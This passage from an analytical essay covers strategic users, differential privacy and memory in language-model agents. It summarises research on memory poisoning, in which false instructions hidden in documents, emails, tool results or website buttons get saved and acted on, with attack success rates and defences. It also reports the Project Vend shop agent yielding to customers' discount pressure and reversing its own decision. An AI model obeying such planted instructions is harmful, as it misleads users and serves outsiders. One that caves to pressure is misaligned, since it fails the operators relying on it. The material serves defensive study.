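McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, observed that this also limits what a person can gain by lying. Someone's expected benefit is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value to them. If no outcome has a negative value, and a lie multiplies each probability by at most e^ε, it also multiplies the expected benefit by at most e^ε. Therefore,

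gain from lying ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (expected benefit from telling the truth).

For ε = 0.1, this is about 10.5%, so a person who expects a benefit of 10 from telling the truth can gain at most about 1.05 by lying.

Suppose a seller asks 1,000 customers what a good is worth to them and then sets one price for all. If 400 truthfully answer 10 and 600 truthfully answer 4, charging either 10 or 4 would earn 4,000. A seller who chooses the price with the higher expected revenue, and 10 in a tie, would charge 10. But if one high-value customer claimed a value of 4, the expected revenue from charging 10 would fall to 3,990. The seller would then charge 4, and that customer would gain 6 by paying 4 for a good worth 10 to them.

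McSherry and Talwar's method draws the price at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with revenue. One answer can change the revenue by at most 10, so for ε = 0.1 the seller can make each price's probability proportional to

exp(0.1 × revenue / 20).

With truthful answers, each price has a probability of 50%. The same lie raises the chance of a price of 4 to only about 51.2%, which is worth about 0.07 to the customer. The seller loses little by randomising here, because both prices earn almost the same. If 500 customers valued the good at 10, a price of 10 would earn 1,000 more than a price of 4, and the seller would charge 10 more than 99% of the time.

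The method works well here because one decision draws on many people's answers. With only ten customers, half of each kind, it would choose the better price only about 51% of the time. It is also poorly suited to decisions about one person based on that person's own record. With ε = 0.1, a seller who wants to offer 4 more often to customers who refused before could raise their chance of getting that price only from about 47.5% to 52.5%. A high-value customer would then gain only about 0.30 by refusing, instead of 6, but the record would be almost useless to the seller. A lender bound by the same limit could hardly punish a default. If it could refuse a defaulter only five percentage points more often than anyone else for two periods, a borrower would gain 3 by defaulting and lose only about 0.2.

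The bound also weakens with repeated use. If a system makes ten decisions from the same data, each with ε = 0.1, the combined ε can reach 1, and the limit on the gain rises from 10.5% to 172%. The bound makes lying less rewarding, but it also gives people little reason to tell the truth, since a careless answer changes little too.

### New accounts

All these rules assume that the system recognises people when they return. A record is usually attached to an account, so anyone who can open a new account can leave a bad record behind. In the lending example, two periods without credit cost a defaulter 4. If she can open a new account for 1, she will do that instead and gain 2 by defaulting.

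A lender could make newcomers pay a deposit or wait for credit, so that a borrower who defaults and starts again loses at least the 3 gained by defaulting. But honest newcomers would face the same deposit or wait. In general, a punishment can't be worse than being treated as a stranger, so a system can punish users severely only if it treats strangers badly.

People will keep an account whose record helps them, so new accounts are less useful as a defence against sellers who keep purchase records. If a seller offers a price of 4 to customers who refused 10, high-value customers will still refuse 10, then return under the same name and pay 4.

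Customers' ability to open new accounts also limits how a seller can use personal services. In the example with improved service, the seller could earn the same 14 by charging everyone 6 at first and returning customers 16. But a high-value customer could then buy at 6, delete the record, and buy again at 6 as a new customer. Acquisti and Varian show that if customers can easily hide their purchase history, the seller has to charge the high price first. In one of their examples, the internet provider AOL protected its low introductory price by requiring a credit card number that had not been used for a similar offer.

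Using several accounts also weakens differential privacy, which limits the influence of each account. A person with ten accounts can change ten answers at once. With ε = 0.1, this raises the limit on the gain from lying to 172%, the same as for ten decisions based on one account.

### Evidence that users adapt

Cen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people change their behaviour to influence a system that learns from them. They built a music player and gave participants different information about how its recommendation algorithm worked. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time.

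The researchers also varied how much participants' actions affected what they would get later, and concluded that a wish to please the experimenters was not the main reason for the difference. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they tried to influence recommendations in everyday life. Some said they ignored content they liked so that the system wouldn't show them too much of it.

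This last habit resembles that of the high-value customers who refuse a good they want, although these users wanted better recommendations and were not trying to take anything from the platform. The survey also relied on self-reports. But the experiment shows that people can adapt quickly once they know which actions a system records, so a designer can't assume that data collected before users knew about a record will predict their later behaviour.

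## Testing memory limits on language-model agents

Participants in the music experiment changed their behaviour once they knew which actions the system recorded. A tester would therefore have to vary an AI assistant's memory and let users adapt to each version to find out whether an assistant that remembers less is harder to exploit. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this test. One varies how much past play an agent can see, several measure how easily outsiders plant false notes in an agent's memory, and one has an agent run a shop whose customers want discounts.

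### Memory settings

A designer can vary at least five things: the visible history, session resets, stored notes, checks on what the system writes in them, and whether each user has a separate store.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways a note can enter an agent's memory. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, apply a standing rule such as "save relevant information", summarise a conversation that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a procedure for later use. The model decides what to keep in every case except the first, where someone else dictates the note.

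Systems also differ in how they return stored notes to the model. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods. ChatGPT includes every stored note, the memory tool Mem0 picks the notes most similar to the user's request, and other systems use a second model to choose the relevant ones.

*What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can switch memory off, delete single notes, or open a temporary chat that adds nothing to memory. A temporary chat helps only if the user thinks of it before starting, so the researchers built a gate that detects topics the user has chosen to protect and keeps those conversations out of memory. These controls protect privacy, but they also let a strategic user choose which conversations leave a record, much as a borrower who has defaulted can escape that record by opening a new account.

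A false note can affect every user if they share a memory store, but only one if each user has a separate store. Dash and colleagues did not test shared stores.

### The Memory Curse experiments

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the visible history. Two or three copies of the same language model played a game for up to 500 rounds and could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The instructions told each agent that another round would follow with 99% probability and that it should maximise its total payoff. The researchers ran every combination three times, with seven open models and four games:

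- The prisoner's dilemma works as described earlier, with different payoffs.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 more and the other loses 2. Claiming 5 counts as cooperation.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
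- In the trust game, each player earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a lone defector can earn 20.

Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, it stayed at 90% or higher for every history of two or more rounds. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the trust game.

| Model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
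|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1% | 0% | 51% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3% | 16% | 29% | 9% | 3% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2% | 39% | 45% | 21% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 22% | 38% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3% | 83% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

Short histories often worked better than long ones, but having no history was usually worse than having a long one. In 23 of the 28 combinations, the agents cooperated more with 80 visible rounds than with none. Like the lender that forgets defaults, an agent that sees no history can't punish defection. The best length depends on the model and the game. With one visible round in the trust game, Llama-3.3 always cooperated and Gemma almost never did.

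### Why longer histories reduced cooperation

A longer history contains both more text and more defections. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues ran a content-replacement test on five models in the trust game. The agents always saw 80 rounds, but the researchers replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. When only the last two rounds were genuine, cooperation rose from 2% to 88% for Llama-4-Scout, from 10% to 84% for Gemma and from 7% to 97% for Llama-3.3. GPT-OSS-20B reached only 36%. With 40 genuine rounds, most of the improvement disappeared. Since the number of visible rounds never changed, length alone cannot explain the collapse in cooperation.

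Llama-4-Scout cooperated 45% of the time when it saw only the last two rounds, and about twice as often when 78 invented rounds came before them, so the invented rounds increased cooperation in addition to hiding old defections. Anyone who can write to such an agent's history can make it cooperate more often.

In another test, the models chose an action without first writing out any reasoning. With 80 visible rounds, this raised Llama-3.3's cooperation in the trust game from 7% to 100%, and Qwen's in the traveller's dilemma from 8% to 85%. The researchers deliberately picked these examples as the largest change for each model. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation at 80 rounds was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and unchanged in 7. In the public goods game, Gemma contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it.

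The researchers also counted words in the models' written reasoning. Words about risk and betrayal were about as common with 80 rounds as with two, but words about trust and mutual benefit became rarer, falling by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that the reasoning became less hopeful about cooperation but not more suspicious, although word counts are only rough evidence of why a model chose an action.

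To test this explanation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B further on examples of reasoning about long-run benefits, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35% to 100%. But such reasoning led to cooperation 98% of the time in the material used for training, and the trained model played with copies of itself. A model that had only learned to always cooperate would score just as well, and any partner could exploit it.

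### Forgiving or exploitable?

The most useful results for a designer come from pairs of agents with unequal memories. In the trust game, two copies of the same model played each other, one with a memory of two rounds and the other with a memory of 80.

| Model | Cooperation with 2 visible rounds | Cooperation with 80 visible rounds | Long-memory agent's estimated lead per round |
|---|---|---|---|
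| Gemma-3-12B | 38% | 18% | 3.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 5% | 3.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32% | 4% | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 41% | 31% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32% | 13% | 3.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the short-memory agents forgivers and the long-memory agents grudge-holders, and blame the grudge-holders for the breakdown of trust. In their reading, an agent that can no longer see old defections gives its partner another chance. But the same figures fit an agent that keeps trusting a partner who keeps defecting.

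The payoffs help to decide between these readings. The paper does not report what each side of an unequal pair earned, so the last column is an estimate. Its appendix gives two sets of payoffs for a round with a single defector, depending on the player's role. In one, the defector gets 20 and the cooperator gets 0; in the other, they get 6 and 2. The average earnings reported for games without history fit neither set, but fit 20 for the defector and 2 for the cooperator. If those were the payoffs, the long-memory agent gains 18 on its partner whenever it alone defects and loses 18 whenever its partner alone defects, so its average lead is 18 times the difference between the two cooperation rates.

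For Llama-4-Scout, two short-memory copies earned about 8.4 each per round, and two long-memory copies earned about 4.3 each. When a short-memory copy played a long-memory copy with the same payoffs, the short-memory copy earned at most about 4.0 and the long-memory copy at least 8.7. The long-memory copy did better than copies in either equal pair, and the short-memory copy did worse. With this model, the long-memory copy therefore exploited its partner by defecting, whatever its reasons.

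The short-memory agent lost little compared with mutual defection, which yields only 4. It lost more compared with the cooperation it could have had with a partner like itself. A designer who controls both agents could therefore gain a great deal by giving both a short history, but a designer who controls only one would mainly benefit the other side by shortening that agent's history.

A real opponent might gain more than these agents did, because the instructions gave each agent its own memory limit but not its partner's. A user who knew that an assistant could see only the last two rounds could defect, cooperate until the defection dropped out of view, and defect again.

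The public goods game gave less consistent results. When one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies, it contributed 38% of the time and they contributed 5%. In any round, an agent that keeps its point earns 1 more than an agent that contributes, so each long-memory agent earned about 0.33 more per round than the short-memory one. But mixed groups of Llama-4-Scout contributed about 90% of the time, more than groups in which every agent had a short memory, so adding long-memory agents does not always spread distrust.

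The experiments included none of the leading models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Cooperation varied so much among the seven open models tested that one cannot predict from their results how the leading models would behave.

### How often false notes get in

Stored notes carry a different risk, because an outsider may be able to write one. In memory poisoning, a document, web page or email that the assistant reads causes it to save a false note, which affects a later conversation. An attack succeeds only if the system writes the note, retrieves it later, and acts on it.

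Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage on six models released in 2026. Models that managed their own memory saved 64% to almost 100% of false notes about the user's preferences or beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, and it saved only 6.5% of false notes designed to affect later actions, such as its tool use. When a separate model managed the memory, it retrieved the false note at least 90% of the time if a later request concerned the same subject, and at most 18% of the time if the request was unrelated.

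Notes meant to affect later actions did so in 60% to 89% of related tasks once they were retrieved. Across all steps of the attack, attempts to change conversational behaviour succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations, and attempts to change actions succeeded 3% to 66% of the time.

How well an agent resists false memories depends on its memory system as well as its model. Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. On average, 34% of false notes got into OpenClaw's memory and 67% into Hermes's. Once written, a note influenced the later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its notes at the start of each session, while OpenClaw retrieves notes only when it runs a search. For attacks that explicitly tell the agent to remember something, multiplying the rates at each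 stage gives an overall success rate of about 8% for OpenClaw and 37% for Hermes. The study didn't measure how useful either memory was to honest users, so it doesn't show whether OpenClaw's caution makes it less useful to them.

### Five memory systems compared

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested different memory systems with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The agent worked through a series of office, banking or travel tasks. A tool result in the first task contained a false instruction, which the researchers had tuned to the memory system being tested. The table shows the results for series in which all the tasks came from the same field.

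| Memory system | Instruction written to memory | Retrieved in later tasks | Carried out in later tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% | 61% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% | 81% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% | 54% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% | 72% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% | 74% |

Graphiti always stored the instruction in some form, but its searches return facts about relationships between things, and these facts often left the instruction out. Under attack, Graphiti was the safest system and completed the most tasks, so a safer memory isn't necessarily less useful. The task scores don't show how well each system would have done without an attack.

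The ranking changed when the agent already had about 50 ordinary conversations in memory and worked on tasks from several fields. The agent then carried out the false instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks with any system, and never with Letta, which had been the worst in the first comparison. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded in at least one later task in 45% of the series. Testing with an empty memory can therefore overstate the risk and lead to choosing the wrong system. Even a low rate per task can add up to a high chance of harm over a long relationship.

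### What defences achieve and cost

The simplest defence is to tell the assistant not to save anything based only on outside text. Pulipaka and colleagues automatically improved the wording of this rule, then let the attacker adapt to it. The table shows how often the assistant saved false notes about preferences or beliefs.

| Model | No defence | Improved instructions | Improved instructions, adapted attack |
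|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 1% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 6% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 0% | 25% |

This defence barely interferes with direct requests to remember something, which all six models still saved reliably. The test didn't cover information a user would want the assistant to learn from a document without being told to.

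Detectors are meant to remove the false note before the assistant reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors that other researchers had built to catch hidden instructions. The best caught 68% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Another caught 52% but flagged 45% of harmless texts, which would make it unusable for most purposes. The best detector caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as an instruction to remember, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining three of them on memory attacks didn't solve the problem.

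Because a false fact can look exactly like a true one, a system may also need to consider where a note came from. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built such a check for assistants that handle email and calendars. Without it, their attacks entered memory about 98% of the time, and about 60% took effect. In one version of the check, a model scores each proposed note, and a fixed formula then calculates

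risk = type × (1 − origin).

An instruction has a type score of 1, and a plain fact has a score of 0. The user's own statements have an origin score of 1, and email from an untrusted sender has a score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a risk of 0.8, and the system rejects it because the limit is 0.6. A false fact from the same sender has a risk of 0, so the system rejects it only if it fails a separate test that combines the note's likely usefulness with its reliability.

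A stricter version adds checks for contradictions and possible harm, and a second screen can recheck notes when the system retrieves them. Torres and colleagues report that their defences sharply reduced successful attacks with little loss of usefulness. They measured usefulness by testing whether the assistant could recall and act on information that had changed, such as a new deadline. An overly strict check might fail this test by blocking genuine updates as well as false ones.

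### Companies that plant notes

Attempts to plant notes already turn up in ordinary use. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opens an AI assistant with a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

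These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how many assistants saved the notes or how many recommendations changed. But the attempts show that the strategic party may be someone other than the user. A user who asks for a summary isn't trying to manipulate the assistant, and may never learn why it later favours one company.

### A shop that went back on its decisions

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic describes how it and the AI safety company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, so the agent had a tool for keeping notes.

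Customers talked the agent into handing out many discount codes, and some got it to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a few items, including a tungsten cube. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent may have lost track of its decision, or it may have had the decision available and given in because it was too eager to please. A better record of its rules would help with the first problem but not the second. Anthropic said learning and memory were substantial challenges and suggested a system for tracking customers.

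The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, included such a system. The shop did better, but Anthropic had also added newer models, better tools for research and stock-keeping, stricter procedures and a second agent as manager. The trial therefore can't show how much the customer records contributed. The agent was still open to persuasion, which suggests records alone did not solve the problem.

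### A test plan

These experiments leave out a direct comparison in which the same adaptive users face several memory settings. Misuse that someone spreads over separate conversations is invisible to a system that judges each conversation alone, so the test has to follow users over many conversations. It could use a simulated shop or help desk with these six versions:

| Version | What the assistant can read from earlier conversations | Check before saving | Store |
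|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | — | — |
| 2 | The user's last two conversations | — | Separate |
| 3 | All the user's conversations | — | Separate |
| 4 | Stored notes | No | Separate |
| 5 | Stored notes | Yes | Separate |
| 6 | Stored notes | Yes | Shared by all users |

The model, tools and instructions stay the same. Versions 1 to 3 then show the effect of visible history, versions 4 and 5 the effect of the check, and versions 5 and 6 the effect of separation. The test would run as follows:

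1. Fill the memory with ordinary conversations before measuring anything, since an empty memory gave misleading results in MemoryDojo.
2. Let simulated honest users bring everyday tasks, some of which depend on earlier conversations or on information that has since changed.
3. Add adaptive users who want something they are not entitled to, such as a second refund or another person's details. They keep their own records, can try again after a refusal, and in some runs can return under a new name. Some of them also supply documents that contain false notes.
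4. Let the adaptive users practise against each version separately, with the same number of attempts. A fixed attack can understate the risk, as it did for Kimi K2.6.
5. Repeat each run with the adaptive users replaced by honest ones. The difference in what honest users lose is the harm that adaptive users caused.

The tester should score loss and usefulness separately, because with a single combined score an assistant could look safe just by refusing nearly everything. Loss covers money, private information and bad advice, with the shop's own losses listed beside those of its users. Usefulness covers the share of honest tasks completed, how often people have to repeat themselves, and how often the assistant wrongly refuses an honest request.

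Each version also needs many runs. With three runs per setting, some cooperation rates in the Memory Curse experiments had standard deviations of more than 20 percentage points. If 300 independent runs produce no serious loss, the true rate of serious losses could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

Two extra comparisons would help explain the results. Some runs could replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effects of content and length. Adaptive users could be told the memory setting in half the runs and have to discover it in the others, to measure the value of keeping it secret. If they do much better when told, the protection depends on a secret that users may eventually learn.

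The operator then has to decide how much usefulness to give up to reduce losses. Suppose that switching from version 4 to version 1 reduces losses by $200 per 1,000 conversations, but honest users complete 100 fewer tasks. The switch is worthwhile only if a completed task is worth less than $2. If version 5 prevents most of the same losses and honest users complete only ten fewer tasks, checking the notes is probably better than having none.
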